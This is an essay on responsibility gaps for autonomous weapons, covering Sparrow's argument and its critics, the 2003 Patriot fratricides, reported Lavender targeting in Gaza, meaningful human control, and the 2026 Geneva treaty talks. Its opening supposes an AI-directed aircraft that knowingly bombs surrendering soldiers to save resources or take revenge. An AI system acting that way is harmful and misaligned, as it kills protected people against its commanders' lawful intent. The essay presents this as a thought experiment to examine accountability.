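Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are clearly trying to surrender. The aircraft has reasons for the attack. It might have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it might have wanted to frighten the soldiers who were watching or to avenge other robots. It has not malfunctioned or mistaken the soldiers for a threat. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we should put on trial when the aircraft does it.

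His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An army can fight justly only if there is someone whom we can fairly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. We cannot fairly hold the programmers responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does.
3. We cannot fairly hold the commander responsible for it either.
4. We cannot hold the machine responsible.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

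The first premise belongs to *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory that deals with conduct during a war. Sparrow thinks we owe even our enemies a minimum of respect, and that we treat them "like vermin" if nobody accepts responsibility for killing them. He also thinks their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why the deaths happened. He adds a practical reason, since nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying the people who committed them. He accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents in war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

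The second and third premises depend on what Sparrow means by autonomy. He holds that an agent acts autonomously when its actions come from its own ends, and that nobody else can be responsible for those actions. This resembles Hart and Honoré's principle that a free and informed act breaks the causal chain, but in their account the person who breaks the chain becomes responsible for what follows. Sparrow's weapon is autonomous enough that no person is responsible for its actions, but it cannot be responsible for them itself.

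### The programmers

Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing the programmers, provided they were not negligent. First, if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the people who deployed it anyway took over the responsibility. Second, and more importantly, an autonomous weapon can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

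In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman replies that this argument confuses two meanings of "autonomous". Following Heather Roff, he distinguishes the power to set one's own laws from the delegated power to carry out a task. The weapons that armies are likely to have soon would have only delegated power, and the people who delegated it remain responsible for how the weapons use it. Himmelreich (2019) assumes that such weapons decide at least in a thin sense, as a driverless car decides to stop when a traffic light is about to turn red. If a weapon's choices go no further than that, they are not much like those of a child who has left home.

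If the weapon chooses only in the thin sense, its choice gives us little reason to excuse anyone, but if it chooses its own ends as an adult does, we might reasonably blame the weapon. Sparrow's argument therefore seems to require an agent somewhere in between, and he points to children as proof that such agents exist.

### Child soldiers

Children make plans and choose among a wide range of actions, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them. Yet young children do not understand the moral significance of killing well enough to deserve punishment for it. Sparrow concludes that some agents are too autonomous for us to attribute their acts to the people who sent them, but not autonomous enough to be responsible themselves. He expects intelligent weapons to be such agents for the foreseeable future.

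Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, agree that such agents exist but draw the opposite conclusion about war. Their example of a real responsibility gap is the murder of the toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-old boys in England in 1993. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen the murder, nobody was fully responsible for it. But when the Lord's Resistance Army abducts children, arms them and leads them into massacres, Simpson and Müller hold its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants responsible. They argue that it is negligent to give someone a task that requires more skill or moral judgement than that person has, even when the task is permissible. For example, someone who hands car keys to a learner and walks away is responsible if the learner crashes.

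The case of Catherine Michael also counts against Sparrow's argument, because the judges treated Michael as having poisoned her baby herself, although a five-year-old gave the poison. An adult who sets events in motion can evidently remain responsible even when a child's choice leads to the harm.

Both objections have limits. Michael wanted the baby dead and Kony wanted massacres, but a commander may want the weapon to accept surrenders, in which case the remaining ground for blame is negligence. Sending a ten-year-old into battle is negligent because ten-year-olds make poor soldiers. If tests showed that a weapon made better decisions than trained adults, it would be hard to call its deployment negligent, and the comparison with children would no longer settle who was to blame for the bombing.

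### The commander

Armies usually hold the officer who orders an attack responsible for its effects. An artillery officer knows that some shells will land off target, and is responsible for the deaths they cause. Sparrow accepts that the same would hold for an autonomous weapon if autonomy meant only unpredictability. But he thinks autonomy must involve more than that, because armies want these weapons partly for their reliability. In his view, the commander is excused because the machine chooses its own targets and its orders do not determine what it does. Similarly, he says a child assassin might be more likely than a bomb to kill the right person, but could still choose to do something else.

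Matthias's argument relies on unpredictability, while Sparrow's relies on the machine's choice. Neither relies on distance. Suppose an officer fires a missile at a particular building a thousand kilometres away, and it arrives an hour later. On Sparrow's view she is responsible, since he thinks existing "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those raised by other long-range weapons. Now suppose she launches an autonomous drone that picks out a man in the next street within three seconds. The drone acts closer to her in time and space, but Sparrow's argument would excuse her because the drone chose the target. He admits that the sense in which it "could" choose otherwise remains "somewhat mysterious". A sceptic may suspect that, without unpredictability or genuine free will, this "could" gives no reason to excuse anyone.

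Himmelreich rejects the assumption that commanders lack control. He argues that they control whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm, and that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. The officer in Sparrow's story can prevent the bombing by keeping the aircraft on the ground, although she does not control which people it attacks if it flies. Sparrow could answer that this gives the officer control over whether to take a risk, but not over the atrocity itself.

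*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, replies that control over the risk is enough for responsibility. For example, a driver who knows that she has epilepsy might set off anyway, have a seizure and injure a cyclist. She has no control over the steering wheel during the seizure, but she is responsible because she knew what might happen and chose to drive. Similarly, a commander who uses an autonomous weapon knows that it may kill civilians, even without knowing where or when.

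According to the chapter, using a machine can still reduce responsibility. A soldier who kills the wrong person because a drone misidentified the target is less responsible than one who makes the same mistake with a pistol. The drone adds a causal step, but it also changes what the soldier knows, so causal distance may not be what reduces the soldier's responsibility. If the drone had only carried the gun and the soldier had identified the target through a clear camera, the extra step would be a poor excuse.

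The chapter also allows that a gap could arise when the consequences are unforeseeable, so the dispute depends on how broadly we describe them. Any commander can foresee that a weapon may kill people it should not, but few would foresee that it might kill prisoners to avoid having to guard them. If the relevant kind of harm is unlawful killing, the commander is responsible, but if it is killing for that reason, she may not be.

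Schieman examines the commander's responsibility by way of a crime by human soldiers. During a deployment to Iraq that began in 2005, Private Steven Green and three other soldiers slipped away from a checkpoint to rape and murder a fourteen-year-old girl, Abeer Qassim Hamzah al-Janabi. Green also shot her parents and her six-year-old sister. He had needed a "moral waiver" to enlist because of his criminal record. On a mental health form, he listed his interests as "None other than killing Iraqis", and before the murders he told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill.

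Green was fully to blame, and Schieman thinks Green's superiors were also to blame for keeping him on duty. This counts against Sparrow's claim that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. If Green's choice to murder did not excuse the officers who ignored the warnings, a machine's choice should not excuse officers in the same position.

But those officers had unusually clear warnings. The doctrine of command responsibility applies to a superior who has effective control over the offenders, knows or has reason to know about the crime, and fails to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. A commander whose weapon had passed every test and had never attacked anyone who was surrendering might have had no reason to know that it would.

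### Deaths that nobody could fairly prevent

Simpson and Müller accept that a robot will sometimes kill someone it should not, even when the people using it are careful, and that nobody will be to blame in such cases. They deny that this makes using the robot impermissible. Engineers already work with a tolerance level, the degree of reliability a system ought to have given its cost, its benefits and the people it puts at risk.

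For example, a town might build a bridge for vehicles of up to five tonnes. If someone drives a seven-tonne lorry over it and it collapses, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and perhaps the inspector too. But if a once-in-300-years flood destroys the bridge, nobody may be to blame, because the money needed to protect it against such a flood could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller distinguish blame from responsibility. A company that sells a useful malaria drug may owe compensation to the few patients it causes to hallucinate, even if selling the drug was justified.

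A bridge mostly endangers the people who benefit from it, whereas a killer robot protects one country's soldiers and endangers the other country's civilians, who never agreed to the exchange. Simpson and Müller therefore ask when it is fair to impose a risk on some people for the sake of others. The policies in the table below all concern a population of 20 million. Simpson and Müller take the starting risk and policies E and F from the philosopher James Lenman, and add G and H.

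| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F leads to fewer deaths than E, but it makes a million people five times less safe than if nobody had done anything. They could reasonably object that others were made safer by putting them in more danger. Nobody could make that objection to G, which makes everyone safer, though some more than others. H would be fairer, since it spreads the same number of deaths equally. But an army cannot choose H, because sending robots instead of soldiers removes the soldiers' risk.

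Simpson and Müller compare a permissible killer robot to policy G. For the robot to be permissible, they require that enemy civilians face a lower risk of unjust death from a force with robots than from an all-human one, and that this risk be as low as technology allows. If a robot meets both conditions and its makers and users follow the rules, it may still kill civilians without anyone being to blame. Sparrow's first premise is then false, because a just war requires risk to be distributed fairly, but does not require someone to be to blame for each death.

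The comparison assumes that the robots would replace human soldiers in the same operations. If a government could fight without losing its own soldiers, it might start more wars, which would put foreign civilians at greater risk overall even if each attack was safer. Simpson and Müller call this objection serious but do not try to answer it.

Their scheme also fits an aircraft that mistakes a bus for a tank better than it fits Sparrow's bomber, which recognised the surrender and attacked anyway. They allow for blameless malfunctions only in machines whose ends the programmers have fixed. When a machine comes close to choosing its own ends, they hold the people who sent it responsible, as they do with child soldiers.

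### Punishing the machine

Sparrow's remaining candidate is the aircraft itself. He argues that holding someone morally responsible makes sense only if we can imagine punishing them, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. We could switch the aircraft off, damage it or restrict what it does, but none of this would matter to it in the way that prison matters to a person. If it could suffer, punishing it for a bomb that another aircraft had dropped would wrong it. It would then be a moral person, and sending it to die would be no better than sending a soldier.

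Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, point out that correcting the software may prevent further atrocities but leaves nobody responsible for the one already committed. They also argue that robots can't be punished the way courts punish corporations, even though corporations feel nothing either, because a fine works by hurting shareholders and other people with an interest in the company's money, and a robot is not made up of such people.

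This premise has met less resistance than the others. The 2025 handbook chapter calls it absurd to hold today's machines responsible, though it does not rule out that some future machine could feel pain. It adds that feeling pain would not be enough to make a machine responsible, since dogs feel pain but we do not hold them morally responsible for the vases they break.

### Accepting blame in advance

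Champagne and Tonkens accept almost all of Sparrow's argument, including the premise that a just war needs someone to hold responsible, but they think he overlooked that someone could volunteer to take responsibility. Under what they call "blank check" responsibility, a president or general would agree, before an army used autonomous weapons, to accept the blame and punishment for whatever the weapons did. This would be a condition of holding the office, much as a ship's captain accepts blame for the crew. A leader who was unsure how the weapons would behave would have good reason to refuse, and if nobody agreed, nobody should use them.

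This reply gives causal distance the smallest role of all the replies. Champagne and Tonkens argue that the agreement itself connects the leader to the killing, even if no other causal link exists. They admit that this resembles scapegoating, but think informed consent removes the unfairness.

Consent alone seems unlikely to make someone blameworthy. If an innocent woman agrees to serve her brother's prison sentence, she does not become guilty of his crime. The leader in the proposal seems more blameworthy, but that may be because she also authorises the weapons and is therefore an ordinary cause of what they do. A test of the proposal would need a leader who signed the agreement but had no say over deployment. Blaming that leader for the bombing looks much more like scapegoating.

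### People who owe an answer without being to blame

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, gives causal distance a more explicit role than Matthias or Sparrow does, listing it as a source of the responsibility gap along with unpredictability, lack of direct control and the division of work among large teams. He thinks the people who write the code and work with the data are so distant from any particular killing that calling them a cause of it would be open to dispute. He does not say how far is too far, and a sceptic can ask whether the distance would matter if the programmers had known exactly what the weapon would do. An engineer who secretly programmed it to bomb surrendering soldiers would be a murderer, even if many years passed and many officers were involved between the programming and the bombing.

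Goetze accepts that perhaps nobody is to blame, and asks what the people involved should do. His answer does not depend on their causal distance from the harm. Suppose a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin. If the parents merely scolded the child, as a stranger might, we would think they had misunderstood something about being parents. They should apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. Goetze calls this vicarious responsibility. It arises from moral entanglement, where it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's behaviour begins.

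Software developers are entangled with their systems in this way. Even when a system learns for itself, people choose the training data, define what counts as success and decide when the training is finished. Goetze thinks that if a weapon kills a child, its developers, along with the soldiers and politicians who used it, owe the family an apology, an explanation and, where possible, compensation. The developers should also change the system, or perhaps stop working on weapons. People owe more when the connection is more central to who they are, so parents owe more for their child's behaviour than citizens usually owe for their state's.

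Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and argues that harms by AI leave too many people responsible, not too few. He begins with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling if the driver shrugged and called it bad luck. Kiener concludes that the driver is morally answerable, meaning that the child's parents can demand an explanation and he has to respond. In general, a person is answerable for a harm if they helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not at fault.

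Many people meet both conditions when a self-driving car crashes. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that speeds up the car when the road looks clear, but the software occasionally mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car accelerates into the fog and skids. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, and neither person was careless, but Carol and Dan both have to answer for it. So do any testers, regulators and interface designers who contributed. According to Kiener, responsibility is not divided like a pie, so adding people does not reduce anyone's responsibility.

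On this view, people whose contribution was small or early are still answerable. The size of a contribution may affect how strong the duty to answer is and whom the victims should approach first, but a person either is answerable or is not. This view creates its own dilemma, because victims cannot practically demand answers from hundreds of people, and picking out a few would be arbitrary.

Whether Goetze and Kiener have answered Sparrow depends on what his first premise requires. If the soldiers' relatives need someone to acknowledge the deaths and explain them, a blameless developer or commander can do that. But Sparrow also asks whom we should try for a war crime, and a court cannot convict someone merely for owing an explanation. Kiener suggests that once people reliably answer for such harms, we may not need blame, except where their answers reveal fault. That is plausible for the car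 in the fog but harder to accept for the deliberate killing of prisoners, where most people want a culprit.

### Whether a gap would be a bad thing

Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps may exist but deny that they are always bad. John Danaher argues in "Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps" (2022) that we should welcome some of them. People sometimes face choices in which every option wrongs somebody, such as which of two patients gets the last ventilator, and making such a choice can weigh on them for years. If they leave it to another person, that person carries the burden instead. A machine could make the choice without suffering for it, but people are spared the burden only if they accept that nobody will be fully responsible for the result.

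This argument is more persuasive for the ventilator than for the bomber. Both patients have a strong claim to the ventilator, so whoever loses it has not necessarily been treated unjustly. The surrendering soldiers were treated unjustly, because the right decision was to spare them and the aircraft bombed them.

The 2025 handbook chapter discusses what we would lose if nobody were responsible. Blame and punishment help to prevent further wrongs, but a programmer may be able to do that by correcting the machine. Punishment also affirms that the victim mattered, but a funeral can do that too. The chapter does not treat these substitutes as reasons to abandon blame, and a funeral is a rather weak substitute. People who die of illness have funerals too, so a funeral cannot convey that someone wronged the victim.

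Philosophers still disagree about whether responsibility gaps are real. *In the loop, out of sync* describes one camp that thinks ordinary standards of fault cover nearly every case, and another that thinks gaps are common because nobody can predict what learning machines will do. According to the paper, even the firmest believers in gaps accept that they depend on the context and that meaningful human control could prevent them. Sparrow wrote in 2007 that requiring a person to approve every lethal attack would avoid the problem he raised in the short to medium term. He doubted the rule would last, because enemies can jam the radio link, combat may become too fast for people, and a country that dropped the rule would gain an advantage.

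Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, describes similar pressure on American forces, which increasingly treat speed as necessary for survival as China tries to make its own decisions faster. He thinks the most pressing ethical danger is that commanders will use these systems as a pretext for giving up responsibility for their own judgement. Belief in the responsibility gap would give an officer such a pretext. If she sent out the aircraft knowing that nobody had tested how it treats surrendering soldiers, she could say that the machine had made the choice, and she might be right on Sparrow's account of autonomy.

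## Human control over weapons: from a campaign demand to a test

Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, thought it would not be enough to require a person to approve every attack, though such a rule would seem to deprive officers of that pretext. In April 2013 it urged the British government to commit to "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, and the phrase soon spread through the debate on autonomous weapons. The group later explained that someone who presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, with no awareness of the situation, has no substantive control.

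Article 36 wanted the person to have enough information about the target, its surroundings and why the system had suggested it. The person would also have to take a positive step to start the attack, and those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would have to be accountable for the result. In 2015 two American defence analysts, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, added that engineers must test the weapon and armies must train its operators properly. The US Army had learned this in 2003, when its Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft.

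### Patriot: about a minute to decide

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer classifies the objects its radar detects. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop.

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was heading straight for them. Their equipment sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but no answer came. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed both airmen in the Tornado.

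The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors, several of which date from long before that minute. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The Patriot computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, covering missiles from all over the world rather than only those Iraq might have, and the descending Tornado met them. The battery had not loaded one of the identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was in the air. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but the army had trained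 them to fire early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded they had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. In early April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to be brought to readiness. According to Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, the director wanted only to prepare for a possible shot. But the system was still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired by itself. The interceptor searched for the non-existent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot.

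The crew that shot down the Tornado chose to fire but was wrong about the target, while the tactical director in the other incident gave an order that set off a launch he had not chosen. An Army board recommended that a general formally reprimand the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thought the board was judging in hindsight, because both crews had done what the army had trained them to do.

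His earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), traces the causes further back. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and the training did not mention it. The crews showed automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. Hawley attributes this to decisions that engineers, trainers and commanders had made years before. He had warned about such failures in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the war, one of the Army's investigators told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

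The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in this war while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. Trusting the software would have made sense under heavy missile attack, but here the batteries might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, the board thought. If the system misclassified one observation in a million, two million observations would produce two mistakes, and a crew that fired whenever the display indicated a missile would fire each time. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

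Hawley writes that the rules had already required "positive human control" over such systems for about twenty years, but that nobody had clearly defined it. In practice, it could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

### Lavender: a reported twenty seconds

The Patriot crew had only one target to consider. Abraham (2024) reports in *Lavender* that in the first weeks of the Gaza war in 2023, Israeli intelligence officers approved dozens of targets a day from a list that a machine had compiled. His investigation for +972 Magazine relies on interviews with six of these officers.

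By their account, Lavender processed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It learned the characteristics of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a member too. Officers chose the score above which someone became a potential target. The list of potential targets had about 37,000 names at its peak, and when officers lowered the threshold, it included police and civil defence workers.

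About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 per cent belonged to Hamas. The military then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the underlying data. One officer, whom Abraham calls B., reported spending about twenty seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. B. described this role as only a stamp of approval. Officers still estimated how many bystanders a strike would kill, but the military reportedly accepted up to fifteen or twenty civilian deaths for a junior militant.

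At twenty seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the sample's error rate applied to the whole list, the list would include about 3,700 people who did not belong to Hamas. The real number could be higher, because lowering the threshold usually adds errors. Checking the target's sex would catch few of these errors. B. said that most occurred when a militant passed his phone to a son, a brother or another man, who would pass that check.

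The IDF, Israel's military, rejects this account. In a statement to the Guardian, it denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described the system as "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people officers could attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Fortune (2024) noted that the officers were anonymous and that it could not verify their claims.

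Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, thinks the two accounts are largely compatible, because the military describes how officers should use the database and the officers describe how they really used it. He notes that the military did not explicitly deny the twenty seconds. He also cites the air force's announcement that it struck 3,600 targets in the first hundred hours, or 36 an hour. He estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at any one time during that period.

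These figures are weaker support than they seem. Ten lawyers dealing with 36 targets an hour would have nearly seventeen minutes for each, which is hasty but far longer than twenty seconds. The first hundred hours also came before the military, according to Abraham's sources, approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists. A former military lawyer replied to Elliott that armies do not need a lawyer to review every target and that anonymous sources should be treated with more caution. The published evidence does not settle how carefully officers checked the names, so anyone judging Lavender has to say whose account they are assuming.

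### Tracking and tracing

Under either account, a person approved the strikes. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws on the philosophy of free will to explain what else that person would need to have control. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people can be responsible for an act even if they could not have brought about anything else. For example, a learner turns right in a car with dual controls. If she had tried to turn left, her instructor would have overridden her and turned right anyway. She still guides the car, because her own decision makes it go right.

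Fischer and Ravizza call this guidance control. It requires that the process behind the act respond to reasons, so that the learner would have decided differently if, say, she had seen a child in the road. She must also have come to regard that process as her own and accept that others may hold her responsible for its results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt these requirements to a machine and the people around it.

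Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. If an army has a reason not to attack people who are surrendering, a weapon that tracks this reason will hold its fire when someone raises a white flag. It has to do so reliably, and someone has to be able to verify that it does.

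Their tracing condition requires that the system's behaviour lead back to at least one person involved in its design or use who has a proper moral understanding of it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and its possible effects, and must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. This rules out an engineer who knows all the code but thinks that only soldiers can be to blame, and a general who accepts all the blame but does not know how the weapon works.

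Both conditions are necessary, and the philosophers do not claim that together they are sufficient.

### Control from far away, and none at the button

Neither condition limits the number of steps between a person and the harm, so tracking can hold across any number of devices and layers of software. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with control in traditional engineering, which depends on how well a controller is causally connected to a machine. Meaningful human control depends mainly on whether the machine's behaviour would change if the reasons changed.

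Suppose a naval captain sets her ship's defensive gun to fire only at objects that approach faster than any aircraft can fly. She knows how engineers tested it and that it holds its fire when a friendly ship is behind the target, and she accepts that she will have to answer for what it hits. Six hours later, while she is asleep, the gun shoots down a missile. The shot was under her control, because the gun would have held its fire, as she wanted, if the object had been an airliner.

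The officer with twenty seconds per name would still have approved the strike if the man on the screen had been a plumber who had borrowed his cousin's phone. Only a woman's name would have changed the decision. The officer was much closer to the death than the captain was to the missile, and a refusal would have prevented it, but the approval depended on just one fact about the target. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* argues more generally that requiring an operator somewhere "in the kill chain" is too loose, since such operators often have little time, incomplete information and a tendency to accept what the machine proposes.

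Here is how the conditions apply to the Patriot incidents and to both accounts of Lavender.

| Case | Did the system track the relevant reasons? | Does its behaviour trace back to someone who understood it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | No, it treated a friendly aircraft as a missile although almost everything in the air was friendly | Doubtful, since testers knew about the errors but the crew did not |
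| F/A-18 | No, the director wanted to prepare and the launcher fired | Doubtful, since the director did not know or had forgotten what the order would do |
| Lavender, as the officers describe it | Badly, if the relevant reason is to spare civilians | Probably to the commanders who approved the lists, but not to the officer who checked the names |
| Lavender, as the military describes it | Yes, if analysts really examined each target | Yes, to the analysts and their commanders |

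Tracing is doubtful in the Patriot incidents because knowledge and authority lay with different people. Hawley had understood the danger since 1992, but he did not decide how the army would use Patriot. The commanders who did seem to have believed that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. They were arguably in a position to understand the danger, because they could have asked for the existing test results. If so, tracing leads to them and not to the crew.

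In the officers' account of Lavender, by contrast, the people in authority knew from the sample that about one name in ten was wrong, and they approved the lists anyway. That makes them easier to hold responsible than the Patriot commanders, even though they were further from each death than the officer who approved it. Experts whom +972 Magazine interviewed for a later article similarly attributed the killing to human decisions about how to use the system, and the magazine noted that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons.

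People are not excused because the system they use fails these conditions. Holbrook's spring gun could not track any reason not to fire, but he still had to compensate Bird. An army may be at fault precisely because it deployed a weapon outside meaningful human control. The conditions describe what a weapon and its users should be like before anyone switches it on, and offer a way to avoid Sparrow's problem of a killing for which nobody is responsible.

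### Whose reasons, and who takes the blame

Critics have long complained that "meaningful" is vague. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes the concept as still vague and contested in law, although it credits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven with a theoretical framework. Their two conditions make the concept more precise, but neither sets a threshold. A weapon that recognises 99 white flags out of 100 responds to the reason for sparing people who surrender, and so does one that recognises 60. Somebody still has to decide how many are enough, much as Simpson and Müller's engineers have to choose a tolerance level for a bridge.

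Tracking also depends on whose reasons count. If the officers' account of Lavender is right, and senior commanders wanted as many targets as possible and accepted one wrong name in ten, then Lavender tracked their reasons rather well. If tracking meant only that a weapon does what its commanders want, a massacre could count as being under meaningful human control.

The condition could be limited to *moral* reasons, which would exclude a wish for more targets. This avoids the bad result but changes the test. An engineer can find out what a commander wants by asking, whereas people disagree about what moral reasons require, for instance about how many civilian deaths a military advantage can justify. The limit also creates a problem with deliberate crimes. If a general programs a drone to bomb a school and it does exactly that, it seems strange to say that the drone was not under his control.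 It may be better to ask first whose intentions the weapon carried out, and then whether those intentions were acceptable. On this reading, the general committed murder with a drone that was completely under his control.

Different people's reasons may also conflict. The Patriot crew wanted to survive the next minute, their commanders wanted to protect ground troops from missiles, and the Tornado crew needed the battery not to fire at them. A system that responded perfectly to the Patriot crew's fear of anti-radiation missiles would shoot early, while one that responded to the Tornado crew's interests would wait. Tracking requires designers to settle such conflicts in advance but provides no method for doing so.

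Another worry is that if the rule requires behaviour to be traced to at least one person, an organisation might comply by appointing someone to take the blame. Champagne and Tonkens's leader, who accepts responsibility in advance for whatever a weapon does, would be one example. The recommended reprimand for the tactical director comes close to another, since it singled out the person nearest the launch, although other people had decided on the automatic mode, the training and the standby arrangement.

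Applied strictly, the condition protects the director, because it requires someone who understands the system, and signing a form or sitting at a console does not give anyone that understanding. But the phrase "in a position to understand" weakens this protection. An army could argue that the director had taken the training course, knew in principle what automatic mode did and should have remembered. Whether that is fair depends on what one can expect of a person under pressure. Hawley thinks people are very poor at supervising automated systems, because they have to stay alert for long periods in which almost nothing happens and then act correctly within a minute. If he is right, a person with a manual and a stop button may have been in a position to understand the system formally but not in practice.

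### Judgment or control

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not use the phrase "meaningful human control" or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons, but the directive exempts some that defend bases and ships against sudden missile attacks under an operator's supervision. A Patriot battery in automatic mode is close to the standard example of an exempt weapon.

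The choice of "judgment" is deliberate. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States argued that the important thing is for weapons to carry out commanders' intentions, and that more manual control does not always achieve this. A guided missile that steers itself gives its operator less to do than an unguided bomb, but is more likely to hit the intended target. This argument is close to the tracking condition, but does not require the intentions to be morally acceptable. The directive has no equivalent of tracing, although it requires training and testing.

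The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, took a stricter position in 2021. It asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For the rest, it proposed limits on the kind of target, the area, the duration and the scale of use, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time. Patriot would remain legal under these rules because it fires at missiles and aircraft, though a crew with one minute and a poor radio link might not count as able to intervene in time. The limits on area and duration reflect a concern similar to causal distance, because the longer a weapon operates after a person activates it, the more likely it is that the facts have changed since the decision. This gives the Red Cross a reason to care about elapsed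 time even if time does not by itself weaken responsibility.

Government experts meeting in Geneva combined the competing terms in their 2025 draft text, which called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The American side can point to "judgement" and the campaigners to "control", while "context-appropriate" replaces "meaningful" as the qualifier.

All these texts apply mainly to weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. According to the officers, Lavender selected the targets, but officers approved them and pilots dropped the bombs, so Lavender would probably fall outside this category. A twenty-second approval may be enough to exempt a system from these rules, even if the approval contributes almost nothing to the decision. The ordinary laws of war would still apply, including the duty to take feasible precautions to verify that a target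 is military.

### What states agreed in Geneva

Those experts worked under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts particular arms. Its parties held a review conference in November 2026, and Løvold (2026) described the proposals beforehand in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. A group of seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

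A large majority of states at the conference wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, but the convention works by consensus. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, the talks ran all night and ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November. The conference adopted a much weaker mandate, which asks states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may impose no legal obligations. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, confirms that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

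Reports differ about who was responsible. The Guardian emphasises Russian objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States.

The states left open whether the instrument will be legally binding. They must agree on its wording by consensus, so any one of the 128 parties can block a definition of human control that would prohibit a weapon it wants to keep.

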